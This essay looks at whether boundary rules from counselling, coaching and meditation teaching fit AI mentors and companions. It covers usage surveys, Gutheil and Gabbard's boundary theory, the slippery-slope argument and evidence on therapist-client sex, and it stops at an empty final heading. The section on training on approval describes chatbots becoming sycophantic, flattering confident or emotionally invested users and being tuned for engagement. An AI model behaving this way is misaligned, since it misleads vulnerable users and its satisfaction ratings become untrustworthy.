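# Boundary norms from the helping professions for AI mentors and companions

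## Human helpers, AI mentors and AI companions

Helpers, such as counsellors, coaches and meditation teachers, are people whom others trust with private matters and may come to depend on for guidance. Some helpers have abused that position by sleeping with the people they were helping, taking their money or controlling their lives. In response, the helping fields wrote rules about boundaries, which are the limits of appropriate conduct for a helper in a given role and setting. The rules cover sex, money, second roles (such as a therapist who is also the client's landlord), how much helpers reveal about themselves, the limits of their competence, and how the relationship ends.

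Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI systems that converse in ordinary language have taken on some of the same work. People ask them how to handle a boss or whether to leave a marriage, and some talk to them every night as friends or lovers. It is unsettled which of the old rules should apply to these systems, and some need rewriting at the least. A ban on borrowing money from a client makes little sense for software, although a company that sells subscriptions to lonely people may have a comparable conflict of interest. Each duty must also be assigned to either the AI model or the provider, the company that trains or runs the system and profits from its use. Since the rules exist to prevent particular harms, the answers depend largely on distinguishing those harms (dependency, undue influence, a helper's overreach beyond role or competence) and on whether anyone can measure them reliably.

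### Three helping fields and who can discipline them

A counsellor treats distress by talking with clients about problems such as depression, grief, panic or a failing marriage, often for about an hour a week over some months. In the United States, every state requires counsellors to hold a licence, usually earned through a master's degree and a period of supervised practice. A state board can investigate a complaint and suspend or revoke the licence, and a client can sue for malpractice. Other countries regulate counsellors less strictly. In Britain, anyone may use the title "counsellor", and discipline falls mainly to voluntary registers. A therapist's duties also continue between sessions. The psychologist Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, lists among them continuing to assess risk, making legally required reports, safety planning, and being able to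 bring in more help when a client needs it.

Coaches work on goals, such as a promotion, a career change or a habit of exercise, rather than illness. The International Coaching Federation (ICF), the field's best-known association, defines coaching as a partnership with clients that "inspires them to maximize their personal and professional potential". In most places anyone may work as a coach, so only the associations a coach has chosen to join can discipline them. Under the ICF code in force since 1 April 2025, members and credential-holders accept that a breach can lead to compulsory training, mentoring or supervision and, at worst, the loss of membership or credential. Health and wellness coaches make a similar pledge in the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* of the National Board for Health and Wellness Coaching (NBHWC), an American credentialing body. Coaches may also join EMCC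 Global, formerly the European Mentoring and Coaching Council.

Few people receive these sanctions. In 2025 the ICF received 39 ethics complaints against coaches, according to its *Ethical Conduct and Compliance Report 2025* (2026). It ruled 26 of them ineligible, for reasons that included business disputes, cases already under outside legal review, and coaches with no tie to the ICF. Five more did not pass the first review, because they lacked evidence or because the complainant had no relationship with the coach. Of the remaining eight, the ICF's Independent Review Board found no breach in four and breaches in two, and the ICF's education arm took over the other two. Both coaches found in breach received a learning plan.

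A case left over from 2024 shows the limit of the system. After a complaint that a coach had provided no agreement and had missed sessions, the board found four breaches. The coach never responded, and their membership lapsed during the process. They must complete a learning plan only if they return to the ICF, and can keep coaching in the meantime. Clients may not know whether their coach is accountable to anyone. In the same year, ICF staff handled 206 cases of people misusing its name or logo, including non-members who called themselves ICF coaches.

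Meditation teachers train people to direct their attention, for instance by following the breath. In Buddhist and Hindu settings, many also guide their students' moral and spiritual lives. Their work ranges from eight-week secular courses in hospitals to leading residential communities where students stay for years. In traditional lineages, an older teacher usually gives a student the authority to teach. States generally do not license meditation teachers. Criminal law and civil suits apply to them as to everyone else, but when misconduct falls short of a crime, often only the teacher's own community can act, and its members are mostly the teacher's students.

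### What counts as an AI mentor or an AI companion

An AI mentor is an AI system that someone uses for guidance, coaching, teaching or counsel on how to live or work. An AI companion is one that someone uses for a continuing friendship, romance or other personal bond. The user of either is the counterpart of a human helper's client.

Both definitions depend on how a system is used. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead defines AI companions by their design, as systems "designed for sustained social and emotional interaction", and studies conversations from two such services, Replika and Character.AI. A definition based on design is easier to apply to a product before anyone has used it. But it leaves out general-purpose assistants, and Nguyen and colleagues note that similar bonds form with those too, sometimes because users deliberately steer them that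 way. In a survey of American adults who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026), 83% had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, within the previous six months, and only 8% had used Character.AI.

The same people also bring these systems questions that once went to a mentor, a priest or a lawyer. In the Elon survey, 31% had used a chatbot to think through major family matters, such as whether to have children, 30% had used one for legal matters, and 26% had used one to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

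One general assistant can be both mentor and companion in a single evening. A 15-year-old in Texas, interviewed for OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), has chatbots write practice test questions for him. He was also so afraid of failing an early chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. A student could easily do both on the night before an exam. Similarly, a woman might ask an assistant after dinner how to request shorter hours from her manager, and get useful criticism of her draft. At midnight, unable to sleep, she might return to the same chat and write that she has had nobody else to talk to since her divorce. A rule written for coaches fits the first conversation much better than the second, even though the software is the same.

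Grohol sorts these uses into three roles, in which AI stands in for a therapist, a friend or a romantic partner, and adds that actual use shifts between them. He argues that ethical obligations differ by role. If he is right, a provider cannot permanently settle its duties by calling its product an assistant.

### How many people use AI in these ways

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Personal uses are much rarer than searching for information. One adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% use one for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, 20% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7%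 for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

The Elon researchers arrived at a far larger number in May 2026, classifying 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from their definition, which included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within that group, 38% had sought advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those shares are about 10% and 5% of all internet-using adults, close to what Pew found.

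Figures for young people vary even more, and again the wording explains much of it. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), also for Pew, McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. RAND, a research organisation, surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had used chatbots for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier and about equal to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. Teenagers who wouldn't say they get "emotional support" from a chatbot may still say they have asked one for help when nervous.

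The shares are higher when survey questions are broader. In March 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed children aged 9 to 17. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all children in that age range. Among the AI users, 49% had sought advice from it on their future or goals. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages and found that nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort, OPB reported. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

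The most quoted figure, 72%, is higher still. It comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* and counts all American teenagers who had used an AI companion at least once, including those who tried one out of curiosity. In the same survey, only about a third had used companions for social interaction or relationships. For emotional support in the narrow sense, the safest figures are Pew's 12% and RAND's 19%, since both come from nationally representative samples. Both are a year old, and at RAND's rate of growth today's shares are probably higher.

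Much of this happens in private. Of the young people in the RAND survey who had taken such troubles to a chatbot, nearly 43% sought this kind of advice at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody. Complaint systems in the human professions depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

### Memory, personas, availability and training on approval

A language model on its own retains no information between conversations. Providers add memory by storing past chats, or notes drawn from them, and including the relevant parts in the model's input when the user returns. The woman in the example above would not have to explain her divorce twice. This memory gives a series of chats the continuity of a relationship, but it also leaves a company with a record of intimate disclosures. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found in the Elon survey that 39% had told AI things they would not tell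 other people, while only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private.

A persona is the character that a system presents, including a name, a manner of speaking and sometimes a life story. It usually consists of written instructions that the software places before the conversation. Either the provider or the user can write these instructions, whereas a client cannot choose a counsellor's personality. Among the Elon respondents, 19% had given their chatbot a name, 16% had customised its personality, and 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them.

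Human helpers sleep, take holidays and see other people. A chatbot answers at any hour, for little or no money, and Grohol counts this among the main reasons people confide in one. People often have to wait to see a human helper. Grohol cites a national study in which only 18.5% of American psychiatrists could take new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days.

To train a chatbot on user approval, developers first train a model to predict text. Then they collect judgements of its answers, either from paid raters who choose the better of two replies or from ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. In the most common method, they use those judgements to train a second model that predicts how much a person will like a given answer, and they adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Much of what the chatbot learns this way is useful, such as clarity and courtesy.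 But people also like hearing that they are right, so answers score well for agreement as well as quality. The result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Research that Grohol reviews found the tendency strongest when users sound confident or emotionally invested, which is often when a therapist would most want to question them. He blames systems built to maximise engagement, meaning the time and attention users give them. That may be true of some products, but a provider with no interest in longer conversations could still end up with a flattering model if it trained on approval and did nothing to correct for it.

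In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% felt that it wanted to keep them talking. Others may feel well served. Of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers warned that the rating might reflect flattery rather than good guidance. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an AI mentor has done its job.

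The provider either chose each of these features or left the choice to the user. A counsellor in private practice talks to the client, collects the fee and answers to the licensing board. With an AI system, the model generates the replies, while the provider trains it, sets its memory and default persona, and takes the money. No licensing board oversees either of them, though some legislatures have begun to pass laws on companion chatbots. The coaching codes apply to AI only through the human coaches who use it, so they do not cover a chatbot that coaches people without one. The NBHWC code, for example, requires coaches to tell clients when they use AI in delivering their services.

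## What a professional boundary is and what it is for

Much of what helpers now mean by a boundary comes from psychiatrists who, around 1990, were trying to understand how therapists came to have sex with their clients. In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), Gutheil and Gabbard examined ordinary parts of therapy, from the fee to the use of first names, and asked where a therapist could go wrong short of sex. They offered a test question, "Is this what a therapist does?" In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998), they defined a boundary as the "edge" of appropriate behaviour. That edge is hard to draw precisely because it depends on the helper's job, the method of treatment, the client and the place.

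The rules are much younger than therapy. Freud sent patients postcards, gave them presents, supported some financially and analysed his own daughter. Melanie Klein encouraged one analysand to follow her to the Black Forest on her holiday, where he had two-hour sessions lying on the bed in her hotel room. People have since cited such precedents at ethics hearings to justify misconduct. Gutheil and Gabbard replied that this behaviour is no longer acceptable.

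### What boundaries protect

A boundary keeps the client's interest first. Apart from the fee, the helper should need nothing from the client. Gutheil and Gabbard quote a case from the psychiatrist Robert Simon in which much of the arrangement gradually came to serve the therapist. A client began returning her therapist's library books as a favour. When she had trouble paying her bill, she agreed to clean his office once a week in part payment, and she also fetched his lunch before each session.

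Boundaries also protect the helper's judgement. Therapists who let a client's bill mount up because they dislike talking about money may soon be too angry to discuss it calmly. One therapist offered a crying client a tissue from a hand-tooled leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as a bribe to head off the anger beneath the client's sorrow. The gift spared the therapist an awkward hour but deprived the client of a chance to say she was angry.

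Finally, boundaries make the relationship predictable. A client who knows when the session will end, and that it will involve only talk, can speak about rage or sexual longing without fearing that either person will act on it. Gutheil and Gabbard call it a paradox that therapists keep the external boundaries so that the psychological ones can give way. In one of their 1993 cases, a woman asked her therapist for more than a year to use her first name. The therapist declined each time and explored the request with her. She later connected her growing trust to the use of last names, because her family had blurred its boundaries to the point of sexual abuse.

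Helpers say little about their own lives for a similar reason. Gutheil's *Clinical Concerns in Boundary Issues* (Psychiatric Times, 1999) gives the example of a client who learns that her therapist is Roman Catholic and then finds it harder to discuss an abortion she is considering. All of these reasons are plausible, but they come from clinical experience and selected cases rather than from comparisons of therapists with strict and relaxed boundaries.

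### Crossings and violations

A boundary crossing is a departure from usual practice that does no harm and may help the client, while a boundary violation harms or exploits the client. In 1993 Gutheil and Gabbard used "crossing" more broadly, for any departure, and called the harmful ones violations. By 1998 they used "crossing" only for benign departures.

Either can happen in any of the nine areas they listed in 1993. The examples below come from their two articles, except for the emergency extension of a session, which comes from Gutheil's 1999 article.

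| Area | A departure that may be harmless or helpful | A departure that harms, exploits or risks doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Writing a letter on the client's behalf | Writing to rebuke the client's employer for overworking them |
| Time | Extending a session in an emergency | Visiting an inpatient for sessions from 2 to 6 in the morning |
| Place and space | Attending the funeral of a client's child | Following a client into the next toilet stall to keep talking |
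| Money | Agreeing openly to treat someone for free | Letting a debt grow without mentioning it |
| Gifts and services | Sending flowers after a long-hoped-for birth | Having the client run the therapist's errands |
| Clothing | Asking a client to roll up a sleeve for a blood pressure reading | Dressing seductively for sessions |
| Language | Using first names, after thinking about how the client will take it | Passing off contemptuous remarks as therapeutic confrontation |
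| Self-disclosure | Using a neutral example from one's own life | Repeatedly burdening the client with one's own problems |
| Touch | Accepting an embrace from a client whose son has just died | Hugging a client after every session and saying "I love you" |

Because both definitions depend on whether an act causes harm, a helper may have to act before knowing how to classify it. In *Preventing Boundary Violations in Clinical Practice*, Gutheil and Brodsky (2008) retell a case from the psychiatrist Robert Waldinger. A 25-year-old woman came to a clinic during a severe economic crisis, and her therapist agreed to treat her for free. Some weeks later she began to fear that he would take advantage of her, and she came close to attempting suicide. She told a consultant that when she was a teenager, her brother used to bring her presents and want sex in return, and she expected the therapist to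 demand something too. The consultant advised him to discuss the fear with her and negotiate a small fee.

Calling the therapist's original offer a violation would be harsh. Gutheil and Brodsky judge a departure by its intent, its effect and whether the helper could have foreseen the harm. Their shortest test is "Cui bono?" (for whose benefit?). They also see a warning sign when the helper would not want to note the act in the client's record, raise it with the client or describe it to a colleague. Repetition is another warning sign.

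The helper remains responsible for a boundary violation even when the client initiates it. Professional codes bind only the therapist, so a therapist who agrees to a client's request for sex breaks the code even though the client asked.

### A hug, a small gift and a trip to the mall

In another of Waldinger's cases, a man of 46 had been in therapy for five years when his mother died unexpectedly. He became suicidal, was hospitalized and got divorced. As he recovered, he thanked his therapist for her stable presence and, at the end of a session, asked if he could give her a hug. She decided on the spot that refusing would hurt him, so she accepted. When she asked him about it at the next session, he said the hug had reassured him that "someone could still stand me". She still worried that she had hugged him out of maternal feeling, so she saw a consultant, who found no evidence of harm and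 agreed that refusing might have hurt him.

That hug was a crossing, but a hug at every session is harder to defend. Gutheil and Gabbard argue that a therapist who regularly hugs a client is often trying to supply affection that the client's parents withheld. The client may then expect the therapist to meet other childhood longings as well, which no therapist can do. But refusing can also distress a client. In *Boundary Violations*, the psychiatrist Kroll (2001) cites Constance Dalenberg's study of trauma patients, which found that unexplained or rejecting refusals of touch and self-disclosure distressed them much more than nonsexual touch or limited disclosure did. Kroll notes that these were patients' own reports, but they suggest that a helper who declines a hug should at least say why.

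Few therapists object to accepting small gifts from clients. In *Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client* (Borys and Pope, 1989), 1,021 American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers reported on their own practice, and another 1,108 rated how ethical the same acts were. About 85% of the first group had accepted a gift worth less than $10 from at least a few clients, and only 3% of the second group thought this was never ethical. For a gift worth more than $50, 45% of the second group said accepting it was never ethical, and another 37% said it was ethical only under rare conditions. The price probably matters because an expensive gift can leave the therapist feeling indebted, or the client feeling entitled to something.

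Even a trivial gift can change the character of the meetings. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who was pouring himself coffee when a client walked in, and who felt socially obliged to offer a cup. The client brought doughnuts to the next session. No one had been harmed, but the sessions were starting to become social visits. A gift from therapist to client can also interfere with the therapy. Freud gave a patient a set of his complete works after hearing that the patient planned to buy them. The patient then found that he could no longer use his dreams productively in the analysis, which Freud attributed to the gift.

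The trip to the mall looks the most irregular of these cases, but it is the easiest to classify. People with agoraphobia fear places that would be hard to leave, such as crowded shops. An established treatment is exposure, in which the client follows a plan for entering the feared place until the fear subsides. A behaviour therapist may therefore drive a client to a shopping mall and walk round it with them. Gutheil and Gabbard write that a psychoanalytic therapist who did the same would be in serious need of supervision.

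For the behaviour therapist, the trip to the mall is usual practice and part of the treatment the client agreed to. A leisurely lunch afterwards is outside that agreement. Regulators have sometimes overlooked the importance of the professional's role. In one case, a community case manager, whose job included practical help and outings, took a client and the client's family to the beach along with her own. When the case manager had to end the relationship because of pregnancy, the client was furious and persuaded her parents to file a complaint. No evidence of exploitation or harm emerged, but the board held the case manager to the standard of a psychoanalyst.

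### The slippery-slope argument

Many warnings against small departures depend on a fear of where they lead. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Sexual misconduct usually begins with small departures that grow.
2. Each small departure makes a more serious one more likely.
3. Helpers who have started down this path often fail to notice, or to stop.
4. Small departures do too little good to justify that risk.

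If all four are true, helpers should avoid even small departures.

The first premise has broad support from case histories. According to Gutheil and Gabbard, a common sequence starts with a switch from last names to first names, then moves to personal conversation, pats and hugs, trips outside the office, lunches, dinners, films and finally sex. Going directly from talk to intercourse is rare. Kroll accepts this premise, though he rejects the argument as a whole.

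But tracing offenders' histories backwards cannot establish the second premise. In an invented example, 6,000 of 10,000 therapists make small crossings, such as accepting a cheap present or answering a question about their holiday. Of the 10,000, 100 eventually have sex with a client, and 95 of those 100 began with small crossings. These numbers fit the claim that nearly all violations start small.

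| | Sexual misconduct | No sexual misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made small crossings | 95 | 5,905 | 6,000 |
| Made none | 5 | 3,995 | 4,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Although 95% of offenders had made small crossings, 95 of the 6,000 therapists who made small crossings became offenders, or about 1.6%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The chance of misconduct given a crossing equals the chance of a crossing given misconduct (0.95), times the overall rate of misconduct (0.01), divided by the overall rate of crossings (0.60), which is about 0.016.

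In this example, crossings still help predict misconduct. About 0.1% of the therapists who made no crossings (5 in 4,000) commit misconduct, and those who made some are roughly 13 times as likely to do so. That would not prove that crossings cause misconduct. A therapist who is inclined to exploit clients may hug them to see how they respond, and a ban on hugs would not remove that inclination.

The result also depends heavily on how common the act is. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 therapists take clients out for dinner and drinks, and 60 of the 100 offenders are among them. Then 30% of the therapists who do this go on to sexual misconduct, and a supervisor who hears about the dinners has good reason to step in. Grouping dinners with doughnuts hides this difference.

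Gutheil and Brodsky defend a weaker version of the argument. They say most crossings, and even most violations, do not lead to sexual misconduct. In the cases that do, they describe a mixture of rationalisation, blackmail and fatalism. The early steps seem too small to matter. Then the client, who has been getting hugs, asks for more, and the therapist gives in for fear that the client will get angry and file a complaint about the hugs. This supports the third premise for some therapists. It also means that punishing small crossings harshly can make escalation more likely, since a therapist who could safely admit to the hugs would have less reason to give in.

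The fourth premise is the weakest. Kroll recalls a case from the psychoanalyst Ralph Greenson in which a trainee was so strictly neutral that he could not respond to a mother's distress about her seriously ill baby. At the next session he still did not ask about the child. The mother told him he was sicker than she was, and she quit.

Helpers also have a prudential reason to avoid small departures, since other people may believe that these lead to serious violations. Gutheil and Gabbard report that in a Massachusetts case, the state board treated the "undisputed level of intimacy" between a doctor and patient as support for inferring that they had sex, although the doctor was eventually exonerated. This risk is a good reason for therapists to keep careful records. But a rule that protects helpers from suspicion can leave a grieving client without a kind word.

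### Whether practice style predicts misconduct

If the slippery slope were a reliable guide, therapists' looser social habits would make likely offenders easy to identify. Debra Borys tested something close to this in her 1988 doctoral research, using data from her survey with Pope. She compared therapists who admitted to sex with clients and those who did not on a "Social Involvement Scale", which included making friends with clients after therapy ended, telling them about current personal stresses, eating out with them after a session and inviting them to a party.

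*Boundary Violations in the Professional Relationship* (Schoener, 1998) reports that the scale correctly classified 55% of the offenders and 79.4% of the others. Gary Schoener, a psychologist who had consulted on more than 3,000 cases of sexual misconduct by professionals, considered this a poor result, especially since 40 of the 44 offenders had had a sexual relationship with a client after therapy ended. One would expect them to score high on a scale that asks about friendships after therapy.

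The rates look worse when the scale is used as a screening test. If the 44 offenders were among the 1,021 clinicians who reported on their practice, the scale would have flagged about 24 of them and missed the other 20. It would also have flagged roughly 200 therapists who had not had sex with a client, so only about one in nine of those flagged would have been an offender.

Borys thought that looser social boundaries might raise the risk of sex with clients, and her data show an association. Offenders were more than twice as likely as other therapists to score on the looser side of the scale. The association is too weak to judge individuals by, and it provides very little evidence about sex during therapy, since at most four of the offenders had offended only during therapy. All of the data came from therapists who were willing to admit, at least anonymously, what they had done.

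Schoener adds that some psychoanalysts, who touch clients very little, have become sexually involved with them, while many body therapists, who touch clients routinely, have not. Supervisors may find other warning signs more useful than touch. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger, 2003) lists crises in the therapist's own life, a tendency to idealise a "special" client, an inability to set limits, and denial that boundary problems could arise. The list is drawn from consulting experience and the literature, and is not a tested screening tool.

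### Criticism of the boundary concept

By 1998, the psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard thought their field had overreacted. Their second article describes an internist whose patient burst into sobs while telling him about several deaths in her family. He called her that evening to ask if she was all right, and she later reported him to the licensing board for calling her at home. A Rhode Island law had defined sexual contact so broadly that it included a therapist viewing a client's inner thigh, which could happen when a client in a skirt crossed her legs. Gutheil and Gabbard asked boards and courts to consider the context of each case instead of using checklists of forbidden acts. They also worried that frightened therapists would avoid the subject of sex, and that clients would conclude their sexuality was too shameful to discuss.

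Kroll went further than Gutheil and Gabbard, who wanted people to apply the concept more flexibly. He thought writers on boundaries had extended it to matters where it did not belong. He examined Simon's guidelines, which told therapists to stay relatively neutral, preserve relative anonymity and keep a stable fee policy. He thought these guidelines described one conservative style of therapy, shaped by psychoanalysis and fear of lawsuits, and that they changed with the culture every decade or so. In the early 1970s, for example, he lived in staff housing on hospital grounds, where patients could watch him with his wife and children. He warned that once such guidelines are published, lawyers can use them in court against therapists who never accepted them.

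Kroll criticizes, among others, a cautionary tale about barter that Simon and a co-author published. On a farming island, a woman with postpartum depression can no longer pay the only psychiatrist. Her husband, a poultry farmer, offers to grow melons on the psychiatrist's land and pay from his share of the income. The psychiatrist instead asks for 5,000 chicks so that her own husband can start a poultry business. The farmer reluctantly agrees, and the psychiatrist's husband becomes his competitor. When the farmer's wife relapses, she feels unable to go back to the psychiatrist. Kroll thinks the story shows the psychiatrist's greed but gives no reason to refuse the melons.

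Kroll did not dispute the ban on sex with clients, and he admitted that his own examples, like his opponents', were selected anecdotes. His point about labels has some force. He cites a survey in which almost 70% of psychologists used self-disclosure as a technique at least sometimes, and it is odd to call something a departure from usual practice when most practitioners do it. But Schoener calls self-disclosure by far the most common boundary violation to precede sex with clients. Both can be right, because something most therapists do will often precede sex with clients even if it doesn't lead to it. Changing the label still would not settle whether a particular disclosure helps the client or unburdens the therapist.

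In *Some Limits of the Boundary Concept* (2008), the psychoanalyst Arnold Goldberg separated the technical question of whether an act is good practice, which depends on the method and its results, from the moral question of whether it wrongs the client. A therapist who answers the telephone during a session is practising badly, but few people would call it exploitation. Sex with a client would still be wrong even if the client's depression lifted afterwards. When "boundary violation" covers both questions, people can mistake clumsiness for exploitation, or treat exploitation as a problem that more training would fix. Kroll had made a similar complaint about remedial courses for offenders, most of whom, he thought, already knew they were doing wrong.

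### Deciding about a particular departure

If context matters this much, helpers need some way of weighing it before they act. For grey areas, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, an American professional body, points therapists to a decision process by the psychologists Kenneth Pope and Patricia Keith-Spiegel. Their *A Practical Approach to Boundaries in Psychotherapy* (2008) sets out nine steps, in substance as follows:

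1. Imagine the best and worst outcomes of crossing the boundary, and also of not crossing it.
2. Look at the research on this kind of crossing.
3. Check the ethics codes, professional guidelines and law.
4. Find at least one colleague who will give honest feedback.
5. Take any unease or doubt seriously, and try to work out its cause.
6. At the start of therapy, explain to the client how you work, and refer them elsewhere if this does not suit them.
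7. Refer clients whom you are not competent to treat or could not work with effectively.
8. Get informed consent for any planned and obvious crossing.
9. Keep notes on the crossing and on why you expect it to help the client.

The first step corrects a bias in the slippery-slope argument, which covers only the risks of acting. If a client invites his analyst to his wedding, the analyst's presence would at best please him and at worst distract him on a day that has nothing to do with therapy. A refusal that they discuss beforehand would probably do little damage. One analyst in Gutheil and Gabbard's 1993 article agreed to attend a client's wedding, then reconsidered and declined. When the client's first child later died, the analyst went to the funeral. Staying away might well have seemed cold. The client found both decisions helpful.

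The method's nine steps are unweighted, so two conscientious therapists could follow them all and disagree. It also requires time to think, and many departures from usual practice happen within seconds as the client is leaving. One therapist was distracted by her mother's illness and felt guilty after a frustrating session. When her client asked where she was going the following week, she told him she was visiting her mother, who was very ill, and he left looking worried. After she returned, she told him she probably should not have burdened him with this and asked how he had taken it. He said his own mother had always confided her problems to him, and Gutheil and Gabbard report that the slip became a useful subject for the therapy.

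## Idealisation, consent and the ban on sex with clients

Pope and Keith-Spiegel's nine steps are for grey areas, which do not include sex with a client. All the major mental health professions forbid it, no matter how carefully the therapist has thought it over or how much the client wants it. The ban rests partly on evidence of harm and partly on the claim that a client's agreement cannot justify the act. That claim makes more sense given that idealising a helper can affect a client's judgement.

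### How idealisation forms and how it feels

In transference, a client redirects feelings and expectations from earlier relationships onto the helper. A client whose father was hard to please may keep expecting criticism from a helper who never gives it. In 1968 the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut described an idealising form, in which the client credits the therapist with the qualities of the parent they needed but did not have. Mild versions are common and often useful, since admiration can keep a client working through painful parts of the therapy. Freud thought such feelings could drive the treatment, as long as the analyst examined them and did not return them.

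Hook and Devereux (2018), in *Boundary violations in therapy*, use the term "adverse idealising transference" for a chronic idealising reaction that damages a person's mental capacity and well-being so much that, over a sustained period, they cannot function in their usual way. Hook and Devereux are both British psychotherapists, and Devereux ran a support service for people who felt that professionals had harmed them.

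In most cases, they think, the reaction takes both a susceptible client and a helper who feeds it. The client often has a history of neglect or trauma. The helper does something that makes the client feel special, such as confiding a story from their own life. The client is ashamed of the feelings this stirs up and hides them, so nobody examines them and they grow. A helper who senses the admiration and is having a bad time at work or at home may respond with longer appointments at the end of the day or a private phone number, and may see all this as extra kindness. General practitioners and psychiatrists can set off the same reaction, often without having heard of transference.

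Former clients compare the state to being drugged or hypnotised. One wrote that after a few hours alone in a room with her therapist, "a large part of my mind had effectively been taken over". Hook and Devereux attribute the distortion to the client's belief that the relationship itself will transform them, through a kind of merging with the helper, whatever the therapy does. A client who believes this will cling to the relationship and put up with a great deal.

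Idealising a therapist can harm clients even when there is no sex. One client had saved enough for eight sessions, and when the therapist suggested using a house deposit to pay for more, the idea "seemed entirely reasonable". Many clients compared their partners with a therapist who listened closely and brought no needs of their own, and those relationships were damaged beyond repair. In a second article, *Sexual boundary violations* (2018), Hook and Devereux describe therapists who hold a client's gaze too long and remark on the client's looks, reject the client who tentatively responds, and then start again. Some idealising reactions last for decades. Hook had one in his own analysis that continued for several years after the analysis ended. Hook and Devereux warn that a therapist who gets frightened and breaks off contact, sometimes by email, will almost certainly make things worse.

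This account draws on Devereux's eight years of clinical work, almost entirely with people whom earlier treatment had harmed. That experience is better evidence of how the harm develops than of how often it occurs. In a survey of more than 14,500 National Health Service patients in England and Wales, about 5% reported lasting bad effects from psychological treatment of any kind, so the adverse reaction probably affects fewer than that.

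### The evidence on sex with therapists

The figures most relevant to the ban come from Pope and Vetter's *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists* (1991). They mailed a one-page questionnaire to 1,320 American psychologists, chosen at random from those who appeared to be in practice, and 647 gave usable answers. About half had treated or assessed at least one client who had had sex with an earlier therapist. Together they described 958 such clients and judged that 866 of them, about 90%, had suffered harm. The share varied with the client's sex and with when the sexual relationship began:

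| Clients who suffered harm, as judged by a later psychologist | Sex began during therapy | Sex began only after therapy ended |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 86% |

Pope and Vetter could not explain the pattern among men and thought it might be an artefact. Of all 958 clients, 11% had needed hospital treatment at least partly because of the sex, 14% had attempted suicide and 1% had killed themselves. Pope and Vetter did not ask whether the sex led to the suicides or attempts. Only 17% of those who had suffered harm had fully recovered.

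The psychologists relied on memory and on what their clients told them, and they decided for themselves what counted as harm. About a third of the clients had been sexually abused as children, which makes it hard to say how much of their distress the therapist had caused. The survey also missed everyone who never went back to a psychologist, which could badly distort the result. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 clients have sex with their therapists and half of them are harmed. If 60% of the harmed clients later see a psychologist but only 7% of the others do, psychologists will meet 300 harmed clients and 35 unharmed ones, and will report harm in about 90% of cases.

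So the 90% figure does not describe all clients who have sex with a therapist. Pope (2001), in *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, notes that other researchers have sampled people who never returned to treatment and have used matched comparison groups, but he gives no rates of harm from those studies. The survey still shows that the harm is often grave, since roughly a hundred clients of the 647 psychologists had ended up in hospital.

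Surveys of the general population avoid this selection problem, though the German ones measured only how common sexual contact is, not how much harm it does. *#patientstoo* (2021), by Clemens, Brähler and Fegert, surveyed a representative sample of 2,503 people aged 14 and over, who sealed their answers in an envelope. In it, 2.2% of women and 0.8% of men reported sexual contact with a health professional, from doctors to physiotherapists, who was treating them at the time. About a third of these people were under 18 when it happened. Seven said the professional was a psychotherapist. Since only 7 to 10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy, this amounts to roughly 3 or 4% of psychotherapy patients, although seven cases are too few for a firm estimate.

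Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, found less, with one report of sexual assault among 244 Germans who had been in therapy within the past six years. That count would miss clients who thought of the relationship as an affair, because they would not have called it assault. In the newest work, *Sexuality and sexual boundary violations in healthcare organisations*, Weenink, Kröger and van Baarle (2026) held 15 focus groups in Dutch mental health and disability care. Focus groups can show how violations arise but not how many clients they harm.

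The rates therapists themselves report are of a similar order of magnitude. Pope pooled eight American surveys in which about 7% of male and 1.5% of female therapists said they had had sex with at least one client. The reported rate fell by about 10% a year over the survey period. Therapists may have been offending less, or become warier of admitting it as the penalties grew.

### What the ban covers

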